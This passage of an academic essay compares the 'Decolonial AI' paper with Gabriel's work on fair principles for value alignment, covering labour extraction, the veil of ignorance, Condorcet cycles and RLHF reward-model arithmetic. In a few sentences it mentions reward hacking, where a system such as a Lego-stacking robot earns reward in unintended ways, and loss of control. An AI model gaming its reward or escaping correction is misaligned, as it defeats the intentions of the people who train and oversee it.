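*Decolonial AI* discusses alignment only briefly. The main text uses the phrase "value alignment" twice, once in a five-sentence paragraph on safety and once in the conclusion's list of technical fields that need innovative research.

The safety paragraph begins with the specification problem, the gap between what people want a system to do and what it does. Mohamed and colleagues then ask whose values and goals the system represents, and "who is empowered to articulate and embed these values". They cite Gabriel's 2020 paper for the relevant ethical theories. They conclude that researchers need to discuss social safety "alongside questions of technical safety".

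The argument depends on the specification problem taking the ideal for granted. An engineer can completely close the gap between the ideal and the system's behavior and still serve the wrong ideal, as with the Indian water filter. More accurate engineering cannot reveal this kind of error, because the engineer measures accuracy against the specification.

The paragraph describes value alignment as bringing the values a system has learnt into line with those of its "human users", which fits poorly with the rest of the paper. In the health-care case, the users were health systems that wanted to control costs, and the people who suffered were patients, who did not use the software. The same is true of predictive policing, where the police are the users. Aligning these systems more closely with their users would not have protected the people Mohamed and colleagues are worried about, so the question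 of whose values count has to cover everyone a system affects.

Consistent with the word "alongside," Mohamed and colleagues do not call technical safety a colonial project or ask researchers to stop working on it. But they give no guidance for cases where the two kinds of safety conflict, for example when better technical control makes a system more useful to a government that wants to track a minority. They also propose no procedure for choosing values when people disagree.

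Mohamed and colleagues first raise the question of whose values count when they complain, early in the paper, that the Asilomar principles left it out. They add that even in discussing weapons, the principles did not recognise that risks to peace and security first affect conflict zones in developing countries.

Mohamed and colleagues make only a brief claim about alignment, and readers who find a full critique of value alignment in the paper are partly extending the argument themselves. Many readers passed over the claim. Royer's *Research summary* (2020), written for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, and Mollema's *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (2024) both describe the tactics at some length but mention safety only as one item in a list.

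### Land and metaphor

The oldest objection to the programme concerns its name and predates the 2020 paper. Tuck and Yang (2012) argued in *Decolonization is not a metaphor* that decolonisation means returning indigenous land and life. They criticised American educators who spoke of decolonising schools, methods or students' thinking. They did not deny that such projects could be worthwhile, but warned that social justice and critical research have aims that "may be incommensurable with decolonization", so that pursuing them is not a step towards it. If they are right, making a toxicity scorer fairer only improves software, and calling it decolonial makes the word less useful to people who are still trying to recover their land.

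Mohamed discussed this warning in his 2018 essay and partly agreed with it. The 2020 paper does not address it, although its own definition of decolonisation starts with "the restoration of land and life". The paper focuses on structural rather than territorial decolonisation.

This distinction is the best reply. Anticolonial writers wrote about language, knowledge and self-image long before anyone applied their ideas to computing. As Mollema recounts, Frantz Fanon wrote about the gap between how colonisers defined Black people by their skin and what those people were in themselves, and Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o wanted colonised peoples to centre their minds on their own languages and cultures again. Neither used decolonisation as a figure of speech. Mohamed and colleagues are working in this tradition when they ask where AI's assumptions come from.

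The reply works better for countries like Kenya or India, where territorial decolonisation has happened and it makes sense to ask what remains. It works less well for the United States and New Zealand, which supply several of the paper's examples, because the settlers never left. A child-welfare model designed with full Māori participation might still belong to a state whose claim to the land some Māori dispute, and the tactics don't address that claim.

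### Whether AI can be decolonised at all

The South African scholar Rachel Adams asked in 2021 whether AI can be decolonised. Mollema quotes her view that decolonial thought is "far more than a tool to problematize AI". She describes it as a politics of resistance "that enters and undoes the object of its critique". On this view, a company that adopts decolonial thinking to improve its products has misunderstood it, because the critique would have to undo the product, or at least the racial divisions and claims to knowledge it depends on. Adams also warns that industry and the state can easily co-opt decolonial thought once it is used for reform.

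In *Artificial Intelligence in the Colonial Matrix of Power*, Muldoon and Wu (2023) trace machine learning's use of categories to European systems of classification, which colonial powers used to rank peoples and dismiss other forms of knowledge. One of their examples is ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures used around the world to train image recognition. The United States supplied 45% of its images, China 1% and India 1.2%. Muldoon and Wu think this imbalance reflects a Western-centred idea of knowledge that better data would not change, though they accept that such cases may seem open to technical fixes, such as collecting more Indian pictures.

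Whether reform can remove the colonial element from AI systems depends on where that element lies. People can change the data, purposes and ownership of these systems, however hard that may be in practice. But if sorting people by statistical patterns is itself colonial, reform would not be enough for any system that does it.

The evidence from medicine counts against the second view. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the health-care algorithm when they sorted patients by race and compared how ill they were. Chen and colleagues also needed racial categories to look for unequal treatment. In both cases, researchers used a classification with a colonial history to expose a harm with the same history. Adams could rightly reply that they left the categories in place, but a researcher who refused to use those categories would have struggled to find the harm.

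Mohamed and colleagues are more hopeful than Adams. They believe that AI can become a "creole technology", the historian David Edgerton's term for an invention that people adapt to local conditions and use in distinctive ways far from where it began, but they admit that technical approaches alone are not enough. Muldoon and Wu also end with alternatives, including language tools owned by indigenous communities. These cases do not settle what decolonised AI would look like at the scale of a large language model, which needs far more data and computing power than most communities have.

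### Ownership and extraction

A company could follow all three of the 2020 paper's tactics without giving up anything it owns. Muldoon and Wu cite the paper with approval and do not criticise its tactics, but their account of how companies produce AI includes much that the tactics do not address.

They first point out that about 60% of the world's tantalum, a metal used in electronics, comes from Africa, and that mining to meet rising demand has polluted water and damaged ecosystems in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The communities closest to the mines often receive the least value from the minerals. The 2020 paper mentions the environment only in passing and does not include mining among its five sites of coloniality.

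Muldoon and Wu then discuss the workers in Kenya whom OpenAI used to help reduce harmful content in ChatGPT. Their employer was Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm that presents itself as an ethical AI company and claims to have lifted 50,000 people out of poverty in East Africa. The workers took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour, while the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. In nine-hour shifts, they read and labelled descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture, and some said the work had left them mentally scarred.

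The tactics seem unlikely to have helped these workers much. The workers could have taught OpenAI's engineers a good deal about harmful text, which was in a sense what the company was paying them for, and a model card could have described their conditions. Neither would have raised their pay, which depended on contracts they had no part in negotiating.

Mollema criticises the tactics directly. Mollema credits reverse tutelage with bringing the people a system affects into its development, where they can point out colonial harms its makers would miss, but warns that it can also repeat an old story of Western generosity, in which the North "allows" the South to take part. To avoid this, Mollema would extend reverse tutelage to any group that AI harms, including oppressed groups within rich countries. This would cover the Black residents of New Orleans, whom Mohamed and colleagues already include.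 The change would also weaken the connection with particular colonial histories, which was supposed to distinguish the decolonial approach from a general concern for the powerless.

Mollema also argues, drawing on Adams, that ethics and participation achieve little if nobody addresses the extraction of resources. Companies could then mention race and historical power merely to look ethical. Murphy and Largacha-Martínez (2022) object to participation on different grounds, arguing in *Decolonization of AI* that participatory design "lacks the philosophical rigor" to challenge the autonomy of AI, which they hold responsible for the colonisation. Mollema takes the idea of "disenclosure" from the Cameroonian philosopher Achille Mbembe and proposes removing the political, ecological and epistemic borders that AI creates or reinforces. This proposal is more ambitious than the three tactics but gives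 engineers even less guidance on where to start.

Mohamed and colleagues do address ownership. They discuss underpaid data workers, want communities to own advanced technologies, and cite Ricaurte's call for changes in data governance and technological sovereignty. They also offer their tactics as openings for further work. But they present ownership as a goal without giving a tactic for achieving it. Higher wages for labellers would probably require unions, labour law or different terms from the companies that buy the work, and an AI researcher acting alone controls none of these.

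Scholars still disagree about whether extraction is colonial. Couldry and Mejias (2026), in *AI's Colonial Reckoning*, defend their idea of data colonialism against the historian Quinn Slobodian, who accepts the word "colonialism" only as a loose metaphor. Slobodian thinks talk of colonialism distracts from the ways the AI industry is ordinary capitalism. Couldry and Mejias reduce colonialism to two principles, a drive to seize vast assets around the world for the benefit of an elite and a mindset that justifies the seizure. They see both in the use of writers' and artists' work to train language models, and in the land and natural resources that AI infrastructure consumes. They agree with Slobodian that capitalism still orders the world, and say they are tracing the colonial continuities that led to its present stage.

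If seizing assets is what makes the industry colonial, as Couldry and Mejias argue, then dialogue and documentation that leave the assets in place do not end the colonial relationship. Couldry and Mejias do not write about the three tactics themselves. The two sides disagree more about history than about what underpaid labellers need. If Slobodian is right, the remedies are those for ordinary capitalism, which also concern ownership and labour.

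Some people who take colonialism seriously as an explanation have also criticized the definition in terms of seizure. E-International Relations' *Between Knowledge and Value* (2023) objects that colonialism was far more than a single process of appropriation, since governments also used colonies to test techniques of rule. Muldoon and Wu report a related complaint from Mumford (2022), who thinks that theories of data colonialism neglect what decolonial scholars said about the false universality of European knowledge. Both criticisms apply less to *Decolonial AI* than to the work of Couldry and Mejias, because *Decolonial AI* examines testing and rule-making and draws heavily on Quijano's account of knowledge.

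### Working for a metropole

Mohamed and colleagues suggest that technology corporations are metropoles, and two of the three worked for DeepMind, which Google owns. A sceptic could suspect that the paper gave Google a reputation for self-criticism without harming its business.

The choice of examples gives the sceptic some evidence. Mohamed and colleagues name Cambridge Analytica, Palantir and several governments in their five sites, but no Google or DeepMind system. They observe that international organisations helping poor countries with AI policy are "still positioned within metropoles" and therefore need to examine themselves, but they do not say the same of their own employer. Muldoon and Wu, by contrast, acknowledge that they work in Australian and British institutions and that colonial structures have shaped their education. In the 2020 paper, besides the disclaimer, Mohamed and colleagues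 briefly express the hope that decolonial theory will help practitioners, "including ourselves", to ask critical questions.

None of this shows that any argument in the paper is false, because the truth of a claim about who sets AI standards doesn't depend on who employs the person making it. Researchers inside a company also have access that outside critics lack, and people who build AI may listen more readily to a colleague. The paper's account of history allows for this, since it describes metropoles learning from the periphery. Mohamed, a South African at DeepMind, does not clearly belong to either the metropole or the periphery.

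The objection is stronger against the paper's tactics than against its diagnosis. Much of what the paper recommends, such as questioning assumptions, publishing model cards and holding dialogues, is work that a company's researchers can do with little resistance from their employer. Giving up control over a product or its profits would meet more resistance. The paper may recommend these tactics because researchers can carry them out by themselves, but they are also the ones that people in a metropole would find easiest to accept.

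Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that decolonial theory has dangers, including crudely opposing the West and the rest, constructing grand historical narratives of injustice, taking the idea of the "global" for granted, and "speaking for the oppressed". To address them, they propose combining the theory with economics, history, literary criticism and other critical approaches. Muldoon and Wu repeat the warning about simple oppositions, using China as an example. China is hard to place in a model with one centre and one periphery because European powers exploited it, but it now pursues its own expansion abroad and wants to lead the world in AI.

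### Whether anyone can test the tactics

Two weeks after the paper appeared online, Royer wrote that the challenge was still to find concrete ways for marginalised groups to have a real influence on decisions. She was sympathetic to the project, but she warned against getting lost in academic jargon and wanted developers to be able to understand decolonial theory. Her criticism can be taken further, because a company can claim to have adopted a tactic whatever happens if no result would count against it.

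Mohamed and colleagues partly answer this criticism by saying that tactics "do not lead to a conclusive solution or method". They expect researchers and communities to work out together what each tactic means locally. This is reasonable, since a procedure that worked in Nairobi might fail in Auckland, and a fixed checklist would repeat the mistake of imposing one standard on everyone. However, they also say that a decolonial approach can strengthen AI's empirical basis and help researchers anticipate and avert harm, which are claims about results that evidence could support or undermine.

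To apply part of the test to the toxicity scorer, researchers could compare its errors on comments by or about different groups before and after affected users gave feedback. They could also count how many of the reported faults the developers corrected, how long the corrections took, and how often the developers overruled the users.

The claim about foresight would be harder to test. Two equally skilled teams could examine the same system before its release, one with a briefing on colonial history and the other with a standard impact assessment. Each would list the harms it expected, and an independent group would later compare the lists with what happened. False alarms would have to count against a team, because otherwise a team could do better just by listing more harms. Mohamed and colleagues report no such comparison. They already knew, or thought they knew, the outcomes of the cases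 they discuss.

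## Fair agreement and colonial power in two papers of 2020

Mohamed and colleagues asked who has the power to choose an AI system's values, but proposed no way of choosing when people disagree. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* is mainly about that choice. Gabriel summarised the paper on DeepMind's website on 13 January 2020, three days before Mohamed and colleagues submitted theirs, and published a revised version in October.

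### Gabriel's case for fair principles

Gabriel thinks the way engineers build a system may limit the values it can follow, so they may partly answer the moral question before they consider it. He therefore doubts the assumption of some AI researchers that they can first learn how to align a system and then give it whatever values people prefer. In reinforcement learning, the method behind the Lego robot, a program is trained to maximise its reward, much as a utilitarian tries to maximise happiness. It is less obvious how to make such a program respect rights, which rule out certain ways of treating a person however much everyone else would gain.

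Gabriel also asks what a system should align with. It could follow a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if they were rational and well informed, their interests, or a set of values. People who have been deprived all their lives may come to expect little, so a system that learned from their choices would treat the effects of discrimination as tastes, a problem decolonial writers would recognise. Gabriel prefers to align systems with moral principles, partly because principles can also settle conflicts between people's interests.

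But people disagree about principles too. Gabriel argues that even someone who had found the true moral theory, and had good reason to believe it, could not simply build it into a powerful technology, because other reasonable people would still reject the theory and she would be dominating them. This concern comes from political philosophy, especially from John Rawls, who thought that free people will always reach different conclusions about what matters in life. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people could accept despite their differences, and suggests three ways of finding them.

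One approach is to look for an overlapping consensus, Rawls's term for agreement on shared principles by people who accept them for different reasons. For example, one person may support a right to life because she believes life is sacred and another because he sees rights as part of a contract between citizens and the state. Gabriel thinks human rights may already have this kind of support around the world. He cites scholars who find justifications for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought.

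People could also choose principles from behind what Rawls called a "veil of ignorance". *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* explains that in this thought experiment they do not know their own social status, race, gender, wealth, abilities or education. In Gabriel's version, they do not know their moral beliefs either. He expects they would want AI to be safe and probably open to human control. More tentatively, he suggests they would oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose.

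The remaining option is to combine the views people actually hold. Mathematical methods of adding up everyone's preferences run into contradictions, so Gabriel has more hope for voting and public deliberation. He and Vafa Ghazavi later used the term "social value alignment" for aligning AI with principles widely endorsed by the people it affects.

### What the two papers took from each other

Mohamed and colleagues cite Gabriel and thank him, and he cites them and thanks Png and Isaac, but neither side engages with the other's main argument. Mohamed and colleagues cite Gabriel only for ethical theories. They do not mention his three ways of finding fair principles, the part of his paper that comes closest to answering their question about power.

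Gabriel cites *Decolonial AI* in two footnotes to the October version. One is about Ubuntu, a sub-Saharan African philosophical tradition which holds that a person is a person through other people. Gabriel lists a relationship-centred ethic of this kind among the principles that AI could align with. *Decolonial AI* is a thin source on Ubuntu, which it mentions only in a list of philosophies that might help to build communities. The other footnote cites the paper for a worry central to the decolonial argument, that people are already imposing values on others through AI. This would make domination a present problem as well as a danger of more powerful systems in the future.

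The January version has neither footnote, and its bibliography contains no work on Ubuntu. It does list Ricaurte's article on data and the coloniality of power, so Gabriel knew something of this literature before *Decolonial AI* came out. The larger change is that in October Gabriel added a discussion of whether existing codes of AI ethics amount to a global agreement, where in January he had moved straight from human rights to the veil of ignorance. He concluded that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI alignment "may be premature".

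He also changed the kinds of AI for which people behind the veil would choose principles. The January list included a "singleton", Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The October list had personal assistants, commercial services, and systems in education, health care and welfare, which are much closer to the cases in *Decolonial AI*.

The acknowledgements and new footnotes make it likely that Mohamed and colleagues had some influence on these changes, but they do not show who persuaded Gabriel to be more cautious about consensus. More than fifty people had given him feedback by January, and others may have done so before October.

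### Human rights and pluriversalism

Pluriversalism seems at first to rule out Gabriel's proposal about human rights. Mohamed and colleagues warn that people who claim a universal ethics have often only generalised the dominant one, and they suggest pluriversal ethics and local design instead. A list of rights for every AI system in the world looks like the kind of universal standard they warn against.

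Overlapping consensus answers part of this objection, because it does not require a Confucian or a Muslim to adopt a Western justification for rights. But they must still accept the same principle, which may fit some societies better than others. For example, a community that owns its songs and stories jointly may get little help from a rule that lets each individual decide whether a company can train AI on her recordings.

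Gabriel gives three reasons against letting each society choose its own principles. A harmful practice does not become acceptable because most people in a country support it. Even decent societies come into conflict when their moral beliefs differ. AI may also be hard to divide by country, as the internet has been. Governments have tried to control the internet locally, but its basic design still has effects everywhere.

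Mohamed and colleagues need the first of these reasons as much as he does. They appeal to human rights when they criticize the policing and identity systems in India and Kenya, but the governments that run these systems could claim to represent local values. Unless some standards hold whatever the local majority thinks, a minority in one of these countries has no standard to appeal to against its government. So Mohamed and colleagues cannot reject every universal principle, and their complaint is better understood as being about who writes the principles and whom they leave out.

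A harder problem for Gabriel is that a global consensus might contain very little. He notes that people widely accept negative rights, such as the right not to suffer violence, but that these give designers limited guidance. Positive rights, such as a right to health care, would give more guidance but have less support. Many of the harms described in *Decolonial AI* are economic, including low pay for data labellers and international rules that suit rich countries. A consensus broad enough to include everyone might forbid AI systems from injuring people without requiring better pay for the labellers.

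Gabriel leaves room for the list of rights to grow. He cites the philosopher Henry Shue, who argued that human rights protect people against "standard threats" and that these threats can change. If digital technologies create new ones, people may have a right to protections they have not claimed before. Mohamed and colleagues could argue that the extraction of data and cheap labour is such a threat, although they would have to persuade the governments and companies that benefit from it.

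### Charles Mills and the worst-off

The philosopher Charles Mills, who grew up in Jamaica, spent much of his career on what Rawls had left out. In his 2005 article *"Ideal Theory" as Ideology*, Mills criticised philosophers who describe a perfectly just society but pay little attention to how actual societies became unjust. He accepted the use of ideals but objected to reasoning from a picture of society in which slavery, conquest and racial hierarchy had disappeared, because people who start from that picture are unlikely to ask how to repair the damage. He also thought that this approach suited philosophers from privileged groups, who had little experience of such injustice.

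Mills's objection applies to the main difficulty with the veil, which is what people behind it assume about the society they will join. Rawls had them choose for a society whose members would follow the principles of justice, so they had little reason to plan for compensation. Hiding people's race from them does stop them from favouring their own group, and Oklahoma State University's *Unit 5*, a philosophy teaching text, defends the veil for a similar reason. It accepts that the veil by itself leads people to ignore the real world too much, but points out that personal concerns and values can bias anyone's thinking about justice.

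Suppose people behind the veil of ignorance are choosing rules for language technology. They might well agree that speakers of every language should have good tools. But unless someone told them that colonial officials had made recordings of an indigenous language, they would be less likely to consider who owns those recordings.

A Rawlsian can reply that nobody can correct an injustice without some idea of what justice would be. Gabriel defends ideals similarly in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment* (2020). He argues that designers who lower their ideals in advance to suit a difficult world will probably build worse systems than they could have. He also worries that national interests influence international institutions too much for those institutions to supply the ideal. On his account, people can identify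 an ideal through a hypothetical choice and then use it to guide what they do.

Such an ideal can be very demanding. In the published paper, Gabriel suggests that people behind the veil might insist on the greatest benefit for the least well off. He adds that applying this principle to the whole world would make helping the people with the least a condition of alignment. By this standard, a chatbot that followed its users' wishes perfectly would still not be aligned if the poorest people gained nothing from it. None of the three tactics in *Decolonial AI* requires as much of companies.

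Gabriel describes this as a strong version of what people might choose, without claiming that they certainly would. Even the strong version does not fully answer Mills, because the worst-off people are not always those who have been wronged. If a company copied an indigenous community's recordings to train a speech system, it would owe that community something even if the community's members had average incomes. A rule based only on who was worst off would instead give priority to poorer people whom the company had never harmed.

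The company could also satisfy such a rule by giving poor countries a useful medical tool without asking anyone there whether they wanted it. Mohamed and colleagues would call this benevolence, which they want to replace with solidarity. Rawls's full theory offers some protection against this. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* explains that the theory includes a principle of equal basic liberties as well as one about the least advantaged, and Rawls did not allow a society to trade those liberties for economic gains.

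In *Contract and Domination* (2007), written with Carole Pateman, Mills kept the veil but changed what the people behind it know. They know that they will enter a society with a history of racial domination, but not which side of it they will be on, and Mills expected them to choose principles of repair. *COVID-19 double jeopardy* makes a related suggestion, to allocate medical resources by reasoning from behind the veil about a society with inequities that history has produced.

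The best way to combine the two papers of 2020 is probably to teach decolonial history to people behind the veil of ignorance. The history would give them the facts they need, and the veil would stop them from choosing rules that favour their own side, but someone would still have to decide which history to tell them.

### Who convenes the discussion

Both papers rely on a 2019 survey by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, who examined 84 sets of guidelines on AI ethics. As Gabriel reports, they found that guidelines that appeared to agree on principles differed on what those principles meant, why they were important, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice. He gives the example of fairness, which some people think concerns only how a system makes decisions, while others think it also concerns who gains and loses from the technology. The survey also found that private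 companies had produced the largest share of the guidelines and, as Mohamed and colleagues point out, that Africa and other regions were under-represented.

Gabriel concludes from this survey that no consensus exists yet. He wants to reach one through a process that includes more cultures, gives concrete guidance and produces principles that people still endorse after seeing them in practice. Mohamed and colleagues treat the same findings as evidence of a power imbalance, in which latecomers must adapt to standards that others have already adopted. If they are right, a long search for better principles has a drawback, because the premature ones are already in use while it continues.

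In the Future of Life Institute interview, Gabriel comes closer to the decolonial position. He agrees that claims of a global consensus on AI principles probably reflect the biases of a small group in the West. He wants a wider conversation partly because people in other cultures may see truths that AI researchers miss. He also thinks people have a right to a say in technologies that will affect them, whether or not anyone learns from what they say. He later worked with Geoff Keeling on a theory that treats alignment as a matter of treating people's claims fairly.

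Gabriel admits in the same interview that his approach is not neutral between all values. It cannot accommodate people who insist on dominating others, and he suspects that any reason for overruling them depends on the moral claim that people are equals. A decolonial critic should have little trouble accepting this claim, since colonial governments denied that the people they ruled were equals.

Gabriel does not explain how people without the power to call a meeting would get their say. In January he thanked audiences at workshops hosted by four universities in the United States and Britain and by the Partnership on AI, which technology companies founded. A philosopher does not need to consult the whole world before proposing an idea. But if similar institutions hosted a discussion that decided something, they would also choose its language, decide who received travel money and write the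 first draft of its conclusions.

### A content rule for three languages

The differences are easier to see in a made-up case. Suppose a country has three main languages, one of which the colonial government used in courts and schools. A foreign company runs the most popular social network there and plans to add a filter that automatically removes abusive posts. Like the classifiers that marked Black and queer speech as toxic, such a filter can make mistakes and remove harmless posts.

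The company has a fixed budget for labelling examples of abuse and must divide it among the languages. Let p be the share of all harmless posts that are in a given language, and let e be the share of those posts that the filter removes by mistake. The overall error is the sum of p × e across the three languages. Suppose that 80% of harmless posts are in the old colonial language and 10% in each of the others. If the company spends most of its budget on the colonial language, the filter wrongly removes 2% of harmless posts in that language and 20% in the other two:

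0.8 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% + 0.1 × 20% = 5.6%

If the company divides the budget more evenly, the error rates are 5% and 10%:

0.8 × 5% + 0.1 × 10% + 0.1 × 10% = 6.0%

An engineer who wanted the lowest overall error would choose the first plan, but people behind the veil who gave priority to the worst-off would choose the second, because it cuts the highest error rate from 20% to 10%. So Gabriel's approach can produce a definite answer, which speakers of the smaller languages would probably prefer to the engineer's.

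Mohamed and colleagues would start with the situation that made the choice necessary. They would ask why so few labelled examples exist in the smaller languages, who does the labelling and for what pay, and whether the company brought its definition of abuse from its home country. They would also ask whether speakers of these languages want a foreign company to judge their posts at all. This question falls outside the calculation, because both plans include a filter.

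A Rawlsian would also have to show that principles of justice apply to the company. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* describes a dispute among scholars on this point. Some think that Rawls's principles cover only institutions with legal powers of coercion, which would exclude a private social network. Others would include institutions that affect people's lives profoundly enough. Mohamed and colleagues avoid this difficulty because they suggest treating technology corporations as metropoles, whatever their legal status.

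Now suppose that the company asks the three language groups to vote, with one vote for each group. They can have a single national rule, separate rules for each language, or a minimal rule under which the filter removes only threats of violence. They rank these options as follows:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | National | Separate | Minimal |
| B | Separate | Minimal | National |
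| C | Minimal | National | Separate |

The national rule beats separate rules, separate rules beat the minimal rule, and the minimal rule beats the national rule, each by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles like this in the eighteenth century, and Gabriel mentions his work among the obstacles to adding up people's views. If the company holds one vote between two options and then a second between the winner and the third option, whichever option it leaves until last wins. The company could therefore get the rule it wanted by choosing the order of the votes, even if it counted every vote honestly.

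The example shows how a procedure that treats all voters equally can favour whoever sets the agenda, although many disagreements do not form a cycle and people may change their rankings after discussion. The company has a further advantage because it never put the option of having no filter to a vote.

The decolonial approach has a different problem, which is that giving a decision to "the community" does not help much when the community is divided. Speakers of one of the smaller languages might disagree, for example, about a word that young people use affectionately and their grandparents consider an insult. The word's history may explain why older people find it painful, but it does not determine whether the filter should remove it. The speakers would need a fair way of deciding among themselves, and Gabriel's paper offers more help with this than *Decolonial AI* does.

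### Testing the veil of ignorance

Gabriel and colleagues at DeepMind later tested the veil of ignorance on 2,508 participants across five studies, reported in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023). Mohamed, Png and Isaac had thanked the first author, Laura Weidinger, among other colleagues in 2020. DeepMind (2023) began its announcement of the results with Gabriel's problem of how to select principles for AI when people do not share a single set of values.

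The studies used a harvesting task in which some members of a group were in a better position than others. Participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help with the harvest. The assistant could work where it would add most to the group's total or give priority to the members who were worst off. Only some participants knew their own position when they chose. Weidinger and colleagues gave participants a real incentive to choose the principle they preferred, and registered their plans for two of the studies in advance.

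Participants behind the veil chose to prioritise the worst-off more often than participants who knew their position. They were also more likely to endorse this choice on reflection, even after they learned how the assistant would affect them and had a selfish reason to change their minds. The pattern appeared whether participants read a description of the task or played it as an immersive game.

People's reasons for these choices matter to Gabriel's argument, because they might favour the worst-off from behind the veil only out of fear of ending up among them, much as they might buy insurance. Weidinger and colleagues found that greater attention to fairness explained the difference, and that attitudes to risk and political orientation did not. This is good evidence that ordinary people can use the veil as Rawls intended, but it does not show that they would reach an agreement, because many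 people can still reject a principle that has become more popular.

The evidence about power is much weaker. The veil in these studies hid only a person's position in the group. Participants still knew their race, nationality and first language, so the studies cannot show what people would choose without that knowledge. The researchers also created the unequal positions, so the better-placed members had not taken anything from the others. Finally, the researchers decided in advance that there would be an AI assistant and which principles it could follow, which gave them the same control over the agenda as the company in the content rule example.

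The researchers acknowledged some of these limits in comments to PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023). They said that they had tested only one specific use of AI and hoped to see the experiment repeated across more regions and cultures. Earlier veil studies had taken place in India, Sweden and the United States. The researchers also said that the question of how to run fair and inclusive processes for choosing values was "still left open".

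A different version of the game could test Mills's objection. Researchers could tell some participants that the better-placed members had seized their land from the others in an earlier round, and tell the rest that the positions were a matter of luck. If people behind the veil demanded repayment in the first case but not in the second, this would support Mills's view that they need to know the history. The researchers could also let the worst-placed members reject the assistant or propose a principle of their own, and measure how much of the harvest people would give up to keep that power.

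## Aligning AI with one person or with a society, from 2021

In the veil of ignorance experiments, several people shared one AI assistant. Most alignment research had assumed a simpler case of one person and one machine. Gabriel and Vafa Ghazavi had criticised this focus two years earlier in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021). They wanted researchers to pay more attention to social value alignment, based on principles that people in very different parts of the world could endorse.

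### Biased algorithms as misalignment

By 2021, two research communities were studying how AI systems go wrong, each with its own standard cases. Researchers on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics wrote about biased algorithms. Technical safety researchers wrote about reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way nobody intended, as the Lego robot did. They also wrote about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct a system or switch it off. Gabriel and Ghazavi treated all of these as alignment problems, and called the biased algorithms cases of "social value misalignment".

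Social value alignment also considers people who are affected by a system but don't use it. The American health-care algorithm, for example, served the health systems that bought it but was misaligned with the patients.

But the word "misalignment" covers problems with different causes. The Lego robot's designers needed a better reward, while the health systems needed a different purpose, or at least a different idea of what they were buying. An engineer can't tell from the word alone whether to change the code or argue with the customer. Social value alignment also needs some limit on what a society can ask for because, as Gabriel had argued, majority support does not make a harmful practice acceptable.

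Gabriel and Ghazavi connect the problem to older work on how technology can lock in a set of values, and on participatory design, in which a technology's users help design it. The sealed light bulb made for Africa is an example of lock-in, because the designers built their idea of the user into the product. Gabriel and Ghazavi think the power and autonomy of AI systems create new problems of this kind.

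Gabriel and Ghazavi also draw on Mohamed's 2018 essay, which had argued that AI only appears to be global. They ask whose values a safe system would follow, which brings a question close to Mohamed's into the study of alignment. The two proposals still differ, because Mohamed was mostly concerned with who does the research and what they take for granted, and a company could try to align its product with a whole society without changing where its researchers come from.

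### A hundred raters and one reward model

The difference between one person and many also matters in training a chatbot. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which DeepMind applied to its chatbot Sparrow in 2022. Human raters compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict these choices, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. LaCroix (2026) objects in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that this method mainly aligns systems with average preferences and obscures legitimate differences between people.

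An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 100 raters compare two answers to a question about whether adult children must support their parents. Answer A says that it is their own decision, and answer B says that they have a duty. Eighty raters prefer A and 20 prefer B. Let r(A) and r(B) be the rewards that the reward model gives the two answers. A standard formula links the rewards to the share of raters who prefer A:

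share preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

For this share to be 0.8, the gap between the rewards must be ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. The rewards then reflect the disagreement correctly. But A has the higher reward, so a chatbot trained only to maximise reward would give answer A every time.

In practice, developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the chatbot's earlier behaviour. Let β be the strength of this penalty, and suppose that the chatbot originally gave each answer half the time. After ideal training, the odds of A against B are:

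e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β) = 4^(1/β)

| Strength of penalty (β) | Odds of A against B | Share of outputs giving A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 94.1% |
| 0.25 | 256 to 1 | 99.6% |
| 0.1 | about 1 million to 1 | 99.9999% |

With a weak penalty, the chatbot almost never gives answer B, which one rater in five prefers. A developer may well choose the penalty's strength, β, for unrelated reasons, such as keeping the chatbot's sentences fluent, without noticing that it also determines how often the chatbot gives answer B.

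This procedure makes sense for one person. If she compared the two answers a hundred times and chose B 20 times, those 20 choices would look like slips, and she would probably want A every time. The reward model also treats the 20 people who disagree as noise around a single opinion. For some questions this is harmless or even useful. If 80 raters choose the right answer to a sum and 20 choose the wrong one, a chatbot shouldn't give the wrong answer a fifth of the time.

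The result also depends on who the raters are. Another hundred people, perhaps in another country, might prefer B by 60 to 40. With β at 0.25, the chatbot would then give answer B about 84% of the time. The company could instead keep the original raters and count each of the 20 who preferred B as w people. The reward gap becomes ln(80 / 20w), which is zero when w is 4. If w is higher, the chatbot gives B more often than A. The mathematics doesn't determine what w should be. Counting everyone once is also a choice, and it favours whichever group the company recruited most heavily.

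Engineers can build systems that preserve disagreement between evaluators. LaCroix mentions "jury learning", which models several evaluators separately so that developers do not have to average their judgements. He accepts that methods using human feedback could represent minority views, but he thinks companies have an incentive to seek one consistent set of responses that is easy to turn into a product.

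### Intent alignment and the case for solving it first

A technical researcher could accept all of this arithmetic and still think other work should come first. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called an AI, A, aligned with its operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He called this "intent alignment" in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP.

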